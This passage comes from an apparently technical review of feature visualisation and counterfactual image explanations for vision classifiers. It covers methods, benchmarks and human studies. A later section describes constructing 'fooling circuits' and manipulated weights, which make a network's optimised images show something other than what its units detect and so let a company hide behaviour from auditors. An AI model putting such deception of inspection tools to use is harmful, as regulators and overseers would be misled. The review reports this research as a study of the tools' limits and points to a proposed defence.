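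A clear shared meaning is useful, but it is not evidence that the raters named what the feature detects, because the features had no known correct labels. In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues added a second force that pulled the images towards a text description while keeping the feature's activation at about 16 to 18. The content of the images changed a great deal as they increased this force, so very different realistic pictures can give the same feature nearly the same activation.

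### Matching real photographs with VITAL

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) avoids a generator because using one makes it unclear which parts of an image come from the classifier. It optimises pixels to reproduce the activations that real reference photographs cause in several layers of the classifier, instead of maximising an activation. For a class, the references are 50 random training photographs of that class.

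VITAL compares activations separately for each channel and ignores where they occur. It sorts a channel's values in the optimised image and in the references, then penalises the squared differences between values of the same rank. If the reference photographs have strong pepper-skin activations in a tenth of their area, the optimised image should too. Filling the frame with pepper skin would raise the class score but also the penalty, so the penalty discourages repetition.

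When there are several references, VITAL first averages their sorted values, which can cause blending. Suppose a red-skin channel has four positions, and its sorted values are 0, 0, 1, 1 for a photograph of a red pepper and 0, 0, 0, 0 for one of a green pepper. The average is 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, and the green-skin channel has the same average. The optimised image should therefore be moderately red in half of the positions and moderately green in half, unlike either pepper. Comparing the image with each photograph separately would not help, because the total squared difference is smallest at the average.

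The supplement to *VITAL* varies the references for a ResNet-50 but does not measure blending directly. The table below gives the FID, which is a distance between the statistics of generated and real images, and how often CLIP and the ResNet itself each recognise the intended class.

| References | FID | CLIP | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of the class | 40.3 | 57.6% | 99.5% |
| 20 of the class | 54.5 | 62.9% | 99.9% |
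| 50 of the class | 58.8 | 66.6% | 99.9% |
| 100 of the class | 59.3 | 65.7% | 99.8% |
| Including 5 from outside the class | 72.7 | 61.0% | 99.97% |
| Including 10 from outside the class | 86.7 | 56.2% | 99.8% |
| Including 20 from outside the class | 113.3 | 47.3% | 99.9% |

With more references of the class, CLIP mostly recognises the images better, but their statistics move further from those of photographs. Averaging several facets could explain this shift, as could a loss of variety, since the FID measures the distance between whole sets of images.

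The last three rows are more worrying. Photographs from outside the class made the images clearly worse by both outside measures, but the ResNet still recognised almost all of these images. So we cannot tell from the classifier's label whether an image contains material that came only from the references.

Clustering the references first, as in multifaceted feature visualisation, is a sensible remedy. For three classes, Görgün and colleagues made ten clusters and produced one image per cluster, using 50 of its photographs. The images covered different parts of the class instead of gathering in one place. The same method worked on mixed hidden units. For example, one channel responded to both abacuses and bell peppers, and separate references gave a separate image for each. This keeps unlike photographs out of the same average, but the clustering determines in advance which facets appear.

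Hidden units pose another problem, because photographs of animals often contain grass that is irrelevant to the unit. VITAL therefore weights each activation by its relevance to the target, which it measures with layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that traces a unit's activation back through the network.

For the ResNet-50, VITAL did far better than MACO and the Fourier method on all three measures. CLIP recognised 67% of VITAL's images and 13% of MACO's, compared with 69% of real photographs. The ResNet itself gave the intended label to only 29% of the MACO images, which is surprising because Fel and colleagues had found that VGG16 correctly labelled 90% of MACO images made from a ResNet. The two experiments differ in their classes, settings and the classifiers used to label the images, so MACO's performance seems to depend heavily on the experimental setup.

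DeepInversion, an older method that raises the class score and also uses statistics of the classifier's activations, came closer to VITAL's results. In its best setting, it had a better FID than VITAL (35.8 against 58.8), and the ResNet recognised all of its images. But CLIP recognised only 30% of them, so VITAL is clearly ahead in how well a different network recognises the images.

For 90 hidden units, the supplement also compares the activations from synthetic images with those from the 50 photographs that activate each unit most. A VITAL image activated the unit more strongly than such a photograph about 56% of the time, compared with 26% for MACO, so making images match photographs does not leave the unit weakly activated.

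In a study with 58 participants, people gave VITAL images higher scores and described the intended class more accurately. In a test with 42 participants, based on the one Fel and colleagues used, the gap was narrower. That test covered only nine hidden units, for which people answered correctly 95% of the time with VITAL, 89% with MACO and 87% with the Fourier method.

### Classifiers with more readable gradients

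Changing how the classifier is trained can also reduce the static. In *adversarial training*, the program searches at each step for the small change to a photograph that most increases the classifier's error. It then trains the classifier to give the changed photograph its original label.

The effect is easiest to see in a linear classifier. If an attacker may shift every pixel value by up to 0.02, the logit can fall by 0.02 times the sum of the absolute weights. For a classifier that uses 10,000 values with a weight of 0.01 each, the logit can fall by 2. For one that uses 100 values with a weight of 0.1 each, it can fall by only 0.2. If both classifiers correctly give a photograph a logit of 1.5, the attack can make the first misclassify it but not the second. Adversarial training therefore discourages reliance on many faint cues, which the optimisation would otherwise turn into static.

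*Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* (Santurkar et al., 2019) showed that following the gradient of a robust classifier can produce recognisable images of a class without a generator. This removes one source of doubt, because there is no generator that could have added a stem or a tail.

However, the image explains the adversarially trained classifier, which may use different features from the ordinary one. In DEXTER's results, for example, an ordinary ResNet-50 appeared biased for the class "jeep", but an adversarially trained version did not. Carnemolla and colleagues also used the adversarially trained version for their main tests of prompts, so an ordinary classifier might have given less favourable results.

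There is also no obvious reason why adversarial training should separate facets. It changes the photographs but keeps the labels, so a single label still covers red and green peppers.

### Does the content come from the classifier or the prior?

Suppose a classifier recognises bell peppers only by patches of glossy green skin. A hand-regularised image might show green fragments, which would be close to what the classifier detects. If a generator is trained on photographs where such skin appears mostly on whole peppers, it would probably add an outline and a stem. The image would look much better, but it would be a worse explanation because the classifier uses neither of those features.

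This affects one of DGN-AM's main conclusions. The 2016 images showed whole, well-formed objects, which Nguyen and colleagues took as evidence that the last layer of CaffeNet captures global structure and not only local cues such as colour and texture. They argue that the structure does not come from the generator. But the generator learned to rebuild photographs of whole objects, so a whole object in the image is by itself weak evidence that CaffeNet captures global structure.

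The opposite error is harder to notice. If a classifier relies on a faint regular pattern left by a particular camera, a generator may be unable to produce it. The search then returns an ordinary object that activates the unit less strongly. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a prior based on natural images may miss unnatural-looking evidence that the model relies on.

Images guided by real references can still include features the classifier hardly uses. For the mushroom class "agaric", the normal VITAL image shows the whole mushroom, including the stem, because agarics have stems, even if the classifier hardly uses them. When Görgün and colleagues weighted the activations by relevance, the image concentrated on the cap and its colour. They describe this as a trade-off between how easily people understand the image and how faithful it is to the classifier.

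The classifier probably also contributes. When Nguyen and colleagues connected a generator trained on ImageNet objects to a classifier of places, it produced alleys and hotel rooms. The generator had not been trained on those classes, so the classifier must have guided it towards them. The same generator did badly with giraffes, which were not a class in its training set, so its training also limited what it could produce.

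Researchers can separate the generator's contribution to an image from the classifier's by changing one at a time. If they swap only the generator, features that disappear probably depended on the first generator. Features that remain may come from the classifier, or from photographs that both generators learned from. If they swap only the classifier, differences that persist over repeated runs must come from the classifier.

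Carnemolla and colleagues made the second comparison using four ImageNet classifiers. The result for "jeep" differed between the ordinary and the adversarially trained ResNet-50, and Stable Diffusion alone cannot explain that difference. The class for baseball players appeared biased in all four classifiers. The team attributes this to the shared training data, but a tendency in Stable Diffusion could have the same effect.

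They also tried to show that the language model and Stable Diffusion do not distort the result. They started the search from a misleading word, such as "lion" for the class "tiger", and the images reached the intended class about as often as before (77% compared with 75%). This shows that the search recovers from a bad start, but it does not test whether Stable Diffusion distorts the result, because Stable Diffusion drew the images in both conditions.

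Comparing generated images with weakly regularised ones can reveal what the generator leaves out. If a Fourier image from the same unit contains a fine stripe that the generated image lacks, the stripe could be an artefact or a real cue. Adding the stripe to ordinary photographs and measuring the unit's activation would help to decide which it is. If real photographs activate the unit much more than any generated image does, they must contain something that the generator has not produced.

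The most convincing check uses a classifier with a known fault. The Waterbirds dataset shows most waterbirds against water and most landbirds against land, so a classifier can succeed by using the background. For such a classifier, DEXTER found words that name backgrounds rather than birds: "seas", "sea", "lake" and "harbor" for waterbirds, and "fence", "woods", "jungle" and "backyard" for landbirds.

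Carnemolla and colleagues used these words to sort the training photographs by background, then trained a new classifier to do well on every group. Accuracy on the worst group was 90.5%, compared with 62.6% after ordinary training. Using the true group labels gave 89.9%, so sorting by the words worked about as well as using the true labels.

A second test was less clear-cut. Carnemolla and colleagues trained a classifier to tell people in their twenties from people in their fifties, with too many men in the younger group and too many women in the older one. A language model then wrote reports from captions of DEXTER's images. The report on the younger group mentioned a slight focus on men, but only after supposed biases in skin tone and facial features that nobody had planted. These extra findings may be true of the classifier, or they may come from Stable Diffusion or the language model.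 People rated this report 4.2 out of 5 for identifying the planted bias, but they already knew about the bias, so the rating is weak evidence that they could have picked it out from the report alone.

To check whether the cues in such reports are real, Carnemolla and colleagues added the main cue from each ImageNet report to a plain prompt with the class name. On average, the proportion of images that the classifier assigned to the class rose from 65% to 81%. It rose for 20 of the 30 classes and fell for three. For "hockey puck" it rose from 0% to 79%, but for "rifle", where the cue was people in dark clothing, it fell by 17 percentage points.

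Stable Diffusion can easily draw all of these planted or suspected cues, such as lakes and people. A harder test would be to plant a cue that Stable Diffusion draws badly, such as a faint stripe in every training photograph of one class, and check whether the method finds it.

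## Editing a real image until the decision changes

A counterfactual image is a real photograph that a program has changed just enough to make the classifier give it a different label. The idea comes from explanations of decisions about people. *Generative Example-Based Explanations* (Vaeth, Fruehwald and colleagues, 2024) repeats the classic example from a 2017 paper by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, in which a lender turns down an applicant with an income of £30,000 and explains that £45,000 would have been enough. This explanation helps one applicant but leaves out most of the lender's rules. Similarly, an edited photograph of a cucumber can show what would make the classifier call that photograph a bell pepper.

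### Weighing a small change against the new label

The program looks for the image x that minimises

λ · (f(x) − y)² + d(x₀, x)

x₀ is the original photograph, f(x) is the classifier's score for the new class, and y is the score the program aims for. The distance d measures how far the edited image is from the original. If the weight λ is too small, the program stops before the label changes. A larger λ gives a more confident label but a bigger edit. Kirilenko, Barbiero and colleagues, in *Generative Models for Counterfactual Explanations*, attach the weight to the distance term instead, so a larger value has the opposite effect there.

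Nothing in this objective favours a single facet. The linear classifier worked out by hand earlier had the weights (0.5, 0.5, −0.5), where the first two values stand for red and green pepper. It gives the example outside the class, (0, 0, 1), a logit of −0.5. Suppose the program starts from that example and aims for a logit of 0.5, which is what either real pepper gets. If d is the sum of the squared changes, the results are:

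| λ | Edited image | Logit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.286, 0.286, 0.714) | −0.07 |
| 1.33 | (0.333, 0.333, 0.667) | 0 |
| 4 | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 0.25 |

With λ = 1, the label does not change. With λ = 1.33, the edit just reaches the decision boundary, and no smaller edit does. Every row adds red and green in equal amounts. The edit in the middle row has a length of 0.577. An edit that adds only red has to reach (1, 0, 1), a change of length 1. Adding red while reducing the third value gives (0.5, 0, 0.5), a change of length 0.707. The blend is the shortest because squaring makes one large change count for more than several small ones. Keeping the edit small therefore causes the blending in this case.

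The result also depends on the choice of distance. If d adds up the absolute changes instead of their squares, it is exactly 1 for all three edits. A slightly larger weight for red would then make changing red alone the smallest edit. Vaeth and colleagues recommend absolute differences for changing a few values and squared differences for broader changes. In a photograph, however, changing few pixels is not the same as changing one facet.

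### What the photograph and the generator add

A photograph already contains an object in one pose against one background, so the program does not have to build a scene from noise, and the distance term penalises adding another object. The searches that Nguyen and colleagues started from photographs in 2016 could still add more ostriches, but their objective had no distance term.

The photograph probably also influences which facet appears. A cucumber needs a smaller change of colour to become a green pepper than a red one, while a tomato is closer to a red pepper. This can only happen if the smallest edit that changes the decision depends on the photograph. It doesn't for a linear classifier, because the weights are the same everywhere, so every photograph gets the same mixture.

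A counterfactual has to be close to the original and get the new label, but so does an adversarial example, so the distance term does not keep the result realistic. Vaeth and colleagues distinguish the two only by realism, requiring a counterfactual to have at least a certain probability under the distribution of real images. Nobody can calculate that probability, so they use a generator to produce the candidates. A generator trained on few images of peppers with red and green patches is unlikely to produce such a pepper. It could still produce a bowl of red and green peppers, though the distance term penalises adding a second pepper.

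Some methods avoid a generator by pasting in parts of other photographs, so the result is a hybrid by design. Vandenhende, Mahajan and colleagues (2022), in *Making Heads or Tails*, required each pasted region to show the same part as the region it replaced, so a bird's head could only replace a head. They also took regions from several photographs, which let them change the label with fewer replacements. These hybrids are less misleading than optimised ones because each piece comes from a known photograph.

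### Why unconstrained edits mix several causes

Even when an edit looks realistic, it can be unclear which part of it changed the classifier's decision. *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint* (Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and colleagues, 2025) shows a photograph of a jay that an earlier method edited until the classifier labelled it "bulbul". The edit changed the bird's head and feathers, the texture of the branch and the copyright caption. Any of these changes, or several together, could have changed the label. A viewer who expects the classifier to rely on the head is likely to attribute the new label to the changes there.

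They therefore choose a region before the edit and keep every pixel outside it fixed. Editing only the jay's head gives a different explanation from editing only its body. By default, the region comes from a heat map of the original decision. The program divides the map into small square cells, adds up the values in each and selects the highest-scoring cells until they cover a set share of the image, such as 10%. The user can also draw the region by hand or use an object's outline from a segmentation model.

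To fill the region, they use a model related to the diffusion model that learned to complete photographs with missing parts. The program mixes noise into the region and removes it in steps, using the classifier's score for the new class to guide each step, much as EnergyDPS uses a feature's activation. The method has no distance term, but the fixed surroundings and the original content that remains under the noise keep the result close to the photograph.

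Sobieski and colleagues tested the method on a ResNet-50 with three pairs of ImageNet classes, using about 2,000 photographs per pair. On the hardest pair, zebras and sorrels (reddish-brown horses), editing 10% of the image changed the label in 95% of cases, compared with 47% to 88% for earlier methods. The FID (lower is better) was 8.0, against 33.1 for the best earlier method. The researchers acknowledge that the comparison favours edits to small regions, which leave most of the original pixels unchanged.

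The appendix and the further experiments also show how often the label changed with other kinds of region:

| Region | Zebra and sorrel | Cheetah and cougar | Egyptian and Persian cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% of the heat map | 94.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Outline of the animal | 98.9% | 99.4% | 99.2% |
| Random shapes covering 10–20% | 87.6% | 96.6% | 96.9% |
| 10%, chosen using only the lowest 30% of heat-map values | 79.2% | 95.7% | 94.2% |

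The random shapes often overlap the animal, and the cells in the last row may contain a few important pixels. Even so, the program could change most labels by editing almost any part of the image. If only the head was edited, that edit must have changed the label. But this does not show that the classifier normally relies on the head, since an edit elsewhere might have worked as well.

Some edits may also work partly through faint patterns, as adversarial examples do. With the same settings, the edits changed an adversarially trained ResNet-50's label in only 36% of the zebra and sorrel cases. Sobieski and colleagues think tuning the settings would raise this figure, so the result is only weak evidence of such an effect.

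When edits were confined to a hand-drawn region, tiger colouring on either the paws or the snout changed the label from "cat" to "tiger", so neither change was necessary. In a photograph of several cucumbers, turning just one into a zucchini changed the label to "zucchini". In a small survey, 13 of 15 people with a background in machine learning found region-constrained edits more useful than unconstrained ones. They only gave opinions on examples from the paper's figures, so the survey does not show that they understood the classifier better.

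### Latent diffusion with pruned gradients

In *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion*, Luu, Le and colleagues (2025) also restrict the edit to a region, but they redraw it with Stable Diffusion. Stable Diffusion works on a latent, a compressed version of the image, which a decoder then turns back into pixels.

The program edits only the region where a heat map for the original label exceeds a threshold. It first adjusts the decoder to reproduce the rest of the photograph accurately. In each round, it adds a little noise to the latent, removes the noise, and runs the decoded image through the classifier. It then computes how the classification error changes with each number in the latent, sets this gradient to zero outside the region, and uses the remaining gradient to update the latent.

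Luu and colleagues call the zeroing step pruning. Without it, faint changes across the whole image could change the label before anything visible happened. Pruning makes the search take more rounds, so visible changes have time to build up inside the region. The researchers prove that the pruned gradient is always less than 90° from the full one, so a small enough step along it still reduces the error. For example, if the gradient is (3, 4) and only the first number lies inside the region, the pruned gradient is (3, 0), at an angle of 53°. Even so, the search may not reach the new label. In a test with 100 photographs, every label changed at a threshold of 0.5. Raising the threshold to 0.7 made the region smaller, and only 95% changed.

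Results for a ResNet-50 were better than those of ACE, an earlier diffusion method that finds the region to change during the edit. For each figure, the table gives the better result from ACE's two versions.

| Classes | Label changed, ACE | Label changed, pruned gradients | FID, ACE | FID, pruned gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra and sorrel | 81% | 98.5% | 67.7 | 63.1 |
| Cheetah and cougar | 95% | 100% | 70.2 | 47.0 |
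| Egyptian and Persian cat | 97% | 100% | 93.6 | 44.3 |

On photographs of faces, ACE had a better FID than the method of Luu and colleagues, who attribute this to how they adapted Stable Diffusion to faces. Their method takes about 150 seconds per image. We can't tell from these figures whether it is better than Sobieski and colleagues' method, because the two papers' figures aren't directly comparable. Both papers tested an earlier method, DVCE, on zebras and sorrels, and its FID was 33 in one and 125 in the other, partly because they applied it to different classifiers.

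A greater concern is that Stable Diffusion also receives the new class as a text prompt. In one example, an Egyptian cat gets longer, fluffier fur and becomes a Persian cat. The fur may be what changed the classifier's decision, or it may be how Stable Diffusion draws a Persian cat. Luu and colleagues avoided DVCE because it also uses an adversarially trained classifier, which can hide what the target classifier contributes, but the prompt could hide this too. Running the edit with the prompt but without the classifier's gradient would show how much of the fur comes from Stable Diffusion.

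Sobieski and colleagues have a related objection to Stable Diffusion. It was trained on about 5 billion images, while an ImageNet classifier is trained on about 1 million, so Stable Diffusion's edits may contain things absent from the classifier's training data. The classifier's response to them is weak evidence of how it normally classifies images. Sobieski's team therefore used a generator trained on the same data as the classifier.

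### From regions to objects and concepts

*FiRe* (2026) points out that the evidence for the classifier's decision can shift during the edit, so a region fixed in advance may stop matching it. *MaskDiME* (2026) adapts the region to the classifier's gradients as the edit proceeds. However, the user then no longer decides which part to test, and the final edit may again combine several causes.

A region can also contain several causes. An edit to a bird's head, for example, can change the beak, the crest and the colour of the eye together. Some recent methods therefore edit objects or concepts. *Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Compositional Generative Models* describes edits to single objects or their parts. *V-CECE* (Spanos, Lymperaiou and colleagues, 2025) suggests a sequence of conceptual edits, so a user can follow each step.

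*Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that lets users switch named concepts on or off. The method builds the classifier into the generator, so it seems better suited to a new system than to explaining a classifier already in use. Switching one concept can change others, because the method preserves correlations between features.

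### Choosing between an edit and an image made from scratch

An edit is better for explaining a single decision, such as why the classifier labelled a photograph "jay" and not "bulbul". The user has to choose the alternative class, and the explanation depends on that choice. Turning a zebra into a sorrel mainly requires removing its stripes. The edit would reveal little about the legs, hooves and mane, which both animals have, even if the classifier relies on them to recognise a sorrel. An image of "sorrel" made from scratch could include them.

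An edit also doesn't show which features already in the photograph the decision depends on. Sobieski and colleagues give the example of a red eye that affects the label only in combination with other features of the bird. If the photograph already has those features, the edit adds only the eye, and a viewer may conclude that the eye alone is enough. The classifier may also rely on a misleading background that the edit doesn't change.

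Editing many photographs of a class and counting the kinds of change shows more about the classifier than a single edit does. But Kirilenko and colleagues note that one photograph can have several valid edits, which may suggest contradictory explanations. It is also unknown whether nearly identical photographs get similar edits.

Images made from scratch suit questions about a whole class, and about hidden units, which have no label to change. They can also suggest what to test with an edit. If an optimised image for "bell pepper" includes a cutting board, the user can take a photograph of a pepper on a board, replace the board with an ordinary plate or tablecloth chosen without the classifier's gradient, and measure how much the pepper score falls. This is safer than letting the program edit the board, because editing almost any region can be enough to change a label.

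## Testing whether the images explain the classifier

If an optimised image explains a unit, a person who has studied the image should be able to predict the unit's responses, regardless of how natural the image looks. They should be able to tell which of two new photographs activates the unit more, and how changing part of a photograph affects the activation.

A person may correctly predict which photograph a unit responds to but not how the response changes when part of the photograph is covered. Suppose a unit responds to leaves, and its optimised image is mostly green. Someone who notices only the colour will often pick the right photograph, because photographs of leaves tend to be green. But they will wrongly expect the unit to keep responding when a patch hides the leaves but not a green wall.

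### Predicting which photograph activates a unit

Borowski and colleagues tested the first kind of prediction on channels of GoogLeNet, using synthetic images made with the method of Olah and colleagues. The 10 participants saw nine reference images that activate a channel strongly and nine that activate it as little as possible. They then saw two photographs, one from the top of the channel's range and one from the bottom, and had to pick the one that activates the channel more. They were right 82% of the time with synthetic references and 92% with photographs. Without references they did little better than guessing, so the synthetic images did help. With photographs as references, they also answered about 3.7 seconds faster than with synthetic images and were more often very confident when they were right.

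In a second experiment, the gap was wider. The 23 participants scored 72% with synthetic images and 91% with photographs. When they saw only one strongly activating reference image, they scored 64% with a synthetic image and 73% with a photograph. Many publications show a single image per unit, so these lower scores probably better reflect how much their readers can learn from it.

People familiar with convolutional networks did no better than people who weren't. Participants did slightly better on channels picked for being easy to interpret than on random ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. With so few participants, a small advantage could easily have gone unnoticed.

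Borowski and colleagues also looked at what made a channel hard, though they judged this by eye and did not measure it. The easy channels seemed to have clear object parts or shapes in their reference images. The difficult ones often had reference images that were very varied or showed conflicting features, as one would expect from units with several facets.

Borowski and colleagues respond to the objection that this test favours photographs by arguing that it is the right test, because people want to understand how a network behaves on natural inputs. They add that supporters of synthetic images claim these images isolate what a unit responds to more precisely than photographs do. If so, that precision should have helped here.

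### Predicting the effect of covering part of a photograph

*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* tested the second kind of prediction, using the same network and visualisation method. The researchers took a photograph that strongly activates a unit and made two copies, each with a square patch covering a different part of it. One patch reduced the activation as much as possible and the other as little as possible. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the unit more.

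The experiment had five groups of 50 online participants. Four groups saw nine reference images each, which were either synthetic images, photographs, a mixture of the two, or photographs blurred except in the most important region. The fifth group saw no references. The two lead researchers also took the test under all five conditions to estimate how well a motivated expert could do.

| Reference images | Online participants | Two experts |
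|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 67% | 69% |
| Photographs | 67% | 73% |
| Five photographs and four synthetic images | 67% | 68% |
| Partly blurred photographs | 66% | 70% |
| None | 60% | 62% |

Every kind of reference helped a little, and none helped significantly more than the others. The 60% without references shows that people can often guess which part of a photograph matters. In a photograph of a dog on a lawn, the dog is more likely to matter than the grass, whatever the unit is. The researchers found that always choosing the copy with the main object uncovered gives 63%, as does always choosing the copy whose patch hides the more uniform area. The synthetic images therefore added about four percentage points to the score from a simple rule that requires no knowledge of the unit.

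The test uses a square patch of fixed size, which cannot cover just an eye or just a glossy highlight, so it may miss the fine distinctions that synthetic images are supposed to show. Participants also tended to do better when the two copies differed more in activation, and for some photographs that difference was small. Both limits make the test harder for all participants, but they do not explain why synthetic images had no advantage over photographs.

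### Larger networks and newer methods

Both experiments used GoogLeNet, the network on which Olah and colleagues developed their method. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, repeated the two-photograph test on nine networks. They collected more than 130,000 responses from over 1,900 people, and about 76,000 of the responses passed their quality checks. The networks ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some were trained on 400 million images instead of about a million.

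They used Olah and colleagues' method again, but its settings suited GoogLeNet, so they used a program to set the number of steps and the strength of the diversity term for each network. Their aim was to get images that activated their units about equally well. They made no synthetic images for the two vision transformers, because they knew of no generally accepted way to do so.

With photographs as references, people were right about 80% of the time for every network, though the newest networks were slightly harder to predict than GoogLeNet. Synthetic images did worse than photographs for every network tested with both. Synthetic images from an adversarially trained ResNet-50 were much more helpful than those from the ordinary version, which fits the earlier finding that such networks have more readable gradients, but they were still far less helpful than photographs.

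Zimmermann and colleagues then made the test slightly harder for two of the networks by replacing the most extreme photographs with ones from around the 99th percentile of a unit's activations. These photographs still activate the unit unusually strongly, since only about 13,000 in a collection of 1.3 million would rank above them. Accuracy fell almost to chance with synthetic images as references, and it also dropped sharply with photographs. People therefore learned little from either kind of image about how a unit behaves below its maximum.

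This harder test could be unfair if a unit's strongest activations came from a different kind of input than the ones just below them. Zimmermann and colleagues checked and found that the activations tapered off smoothly, without a separate peak at the top. A unit could still have several facets, though. If red and green peppers activate it about equally, its activations can have a single smooth distribution even when the references show only red peppers and the test photograph shows a green one.

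Testing people is also expensive. Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. They published their data so that others could look for an automatic substitute. The first measures they tried, based on how concentrated or how rare a unit's activations are, did not predict which units people understand.

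Some newer methods, including MACO and VITAL, have been through tests like the one with covered photographs, but those tests compared synthetic images only with one another or with no images. They don't show whether the newer images would do better than real photographs, which beat the older method's images. The user studies of DEXTER and EnergyDPS tested whether people could describe or match the images, which doesn't require predicting anything about the network.

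### A network built to produce a misleading image

The human experiments measure what people learn from an optimised image, but they do not test whether the image can misrepresent what a unit responds to. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) showed in *Don't trust your eyes* that it can, by building a network in which a unit responds to feathers in photographs but its optimised image shows a doughnut.

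They call the added part a *fooling circuit*. It relies on the fact that an optimised image looks different from a photograph at every stage, from the initial noise to the final result. A small classifier can therefore tell the two apart, and theirs was right 99.5% of the time. Its output, z, is 1 for a photograph and 0 for anything else. The deceptive unit combines the existing feather and doughnut units as follows:

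activation = max(0, doughnut − k·z) + max(0, feather + k·z − k)

where k is a number larger than either unit ever reaches. Take k = 10. For a photograph that activates the feather unit at 5 and the doughnut unit at 2, the first term is max(0, 2 − 10) = 0 and the second is max(0, 5 + 10 − 10) = 5. Only the feathers count. For a synthetic image with the same two activations, the first term is 2 and the second is max(0, 5 − 10) = 0. The gradient now comes only from the doughnut unit, so the search draws a doughnut.

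Geirhos and colleagues did this for every unit in GoogLeNet's last layer and could give each class the image of another class, or a picture of the Mona Lisa. The network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

A second construction did not need a classifier. Optimised images usually activate a unit much more strongly than any photograph does, so Geirhos and colleagues added parts to a ResNet-50 that stay inactive until the activation exceeds that range. All 512 channels of one layer then produced nearly the same image, while the network's accuracy did not change. In ordinary networks too, training determines how a unit responds to photographs but places little direct constraint on activations that no photograph reaches, and the optimisation often ends at such activations.

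Both constructions add parts that an inspector could find by examining the network. Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues later showed, in *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*, that someone can change a network's synthetic images without altering its architecture and with little loss of performance, and they proposed a defence. Nanfack, Eickenberg and Belilovsky (2024), in *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits*, found that a unit's synthetic images and the photographs that activate it most can be made misleading at the same time.

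Few people who study a network have reason to suspect sabotage, and Geirhos and colleagues say the scenario may rarely be plausible. It matters most for audits, because a regulator who receives a finished network from a company cannot rely on optimised images to reveal what the company wants to hide. For everyone else, the constructions prove only that two networks can respond almost identically to photographs and still give completely different optimised images.

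### How synthetic images pass through the layers

In a fooling circuit, photographs and synthetic images reach the same unit by different routes. Geirhos and colleagues tested whether something similar happens in an unmodified GoogLeNet. In each layer, they compared the activations caused by images optimised for a class with those caused by photographs of the same class.

Their measure was Spearman's rank correlation, which is high when two images rank a layer's activations in nearly the same order. They rescaled it so that 1 is the average similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the average between photographs of different classes:

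rescaled similarity = (s − s_different) / (s_same − s_different)

For example, suppose two photographs of cats have a correlation of 0.5 in some layer, and a photograph of a cat and one of an aeroplane have a correlation of 0.3. If an optimised cat image and a photograph of a cat have a correlation of 0.32, the rescaled value is 0.1, which means the optimised image is hardly more similar to a photograph of a cat than a photograph of an aeroplane is.

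The rescaled similarity was close to zero through about the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. Some rise near the output is expected, since the search raises the score for the target class. Geirhos and colleagues accept that an optimised image may differ from photographs in simple features such as edges. But they argue that, because the middle layers are supposed to detect parts of objects, a good cat image should activate the same part detectors there as a photograph of a cat. They conclude that these images do not explain how the network processes natural images.

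The measurement does not fully support that conclusion, because the correlation covers all of a layer's activations, including many that do not affect the class score. Two photographs of cats may have similar activations partly because both contain a sofa, but an image that isolates the cause of a high score should leave out the sofa. A better test would compare only the activations that contribute to the score, as Dreyer and colleagues did when they sorted photographs by the contributions from the layer below. If the optimised image still differed from photographs, that would be much stronger evidence that the network reaches the score in a different way.

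Geirhos and colleagues describe the comparison as a necessary but not sufficient check, so an image that passes may still mislead. This matters especially for VITAL, whose objective should make its images do well on such a check almost by design. We would therefore learn less from a good result for these images than for an image made without that objective.

### What a maximum reveals about a function

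Geirhos and colleagues also ask whether a better search could make optimised images reliable. They treat a unit as a function f that gives every image x an activation between 0 and 1. They assume that the search works perfectly and finds the images with the highest and lowest activations, along with those two activations. They then ask whether a person could use this information to predict f(x) for another image.

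Without looking at the images, the person can guess halfway between the lowest and highest activation and never be wrong by more than half the range. Geirhos and colleagues prove that for a general neural network, no method of interpreting the two images can guarantee a smaller error.

A function of a single number is enough to show why. Let x be the amount of gloss on a pepper, from 0 for matt to 1 for fully glossy, and consider two units:

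- Unit A stays at 0 until x reaches 0.5, then rises in a straight line to 1 at x = 1.
- Unit B rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 between x = 0 and x = 0.5, then stays at 1.

For both units, the image with the lowest activation can be a matt pepper and the image with the highest can be a fully glossy one. The flat stretches create ties, but a very slight slope would remove them and change almost nothing else. At x = 0.5, unit A has an activation of 0 and unit B has 1. Anyone who sees only the two images has to make the same guess for both units. A guess of 0.5 is wrong by 0.5 for each, and any other guess is further off for one of them. The person cannot even tell whether the activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

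Knowing more about the unit often doesn't help. Units A and B both rise without ever falling, and both consist of straight pieces, so a ReLU network can compute either one exactly. Training doesn't rule out either one, because each is the best possible answer for some data. Even if the person knows the function is convex (curved upwards like a bowl), no method can guarantee an error below a quarter of the range.

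Stronger assumptions restore the inference. If f is a straight line in one variable, its values at the two ends determine all the values between them. A limit on how fast f can change also helps if it is low enough. Suppose the activation can change by at most 1.2 for each unit of gloss. At x = 0.8 it must then be at least 1 − 0.2 × 1.2 = 0.76, which is near the maximum. With a limit of 2 or more, units A and B are both possible again. For an ordinary image classifier, a limit low enough to help is unlikely to hold everywhere, because tiny adversarial changes to an image can change a score a great deal.

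When there are two inputs, a straight-line relationship is no longer enough to work out a unit's other activations from its optimised image. Suppose two pixels have values from 0 to 1. One unit computes 0.9 times the first pixel plus 0.1 times the second, and another unit has the weights swapped. Both units reach their maximum of 1 when both pixels are fully bright, so their optimised images are identical. But when the first pixel is 1 and the second is 0, the first unit's activation is 0.9 and the second unit's is 0.1.

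The earlier result, that the optimised image for a weighted sum is a picture of its weights, depends on how the input is limited. Here each pixel has its own limit, so the search sets both pixels to their maximum. If the limit applies to the length of the whole image instead, the first unit's best input is about (0.994, 0.110), which shows the weights. But this helps only someone who already knows that the unit computes a weighted sum, and units deep inside a network do not compute one.

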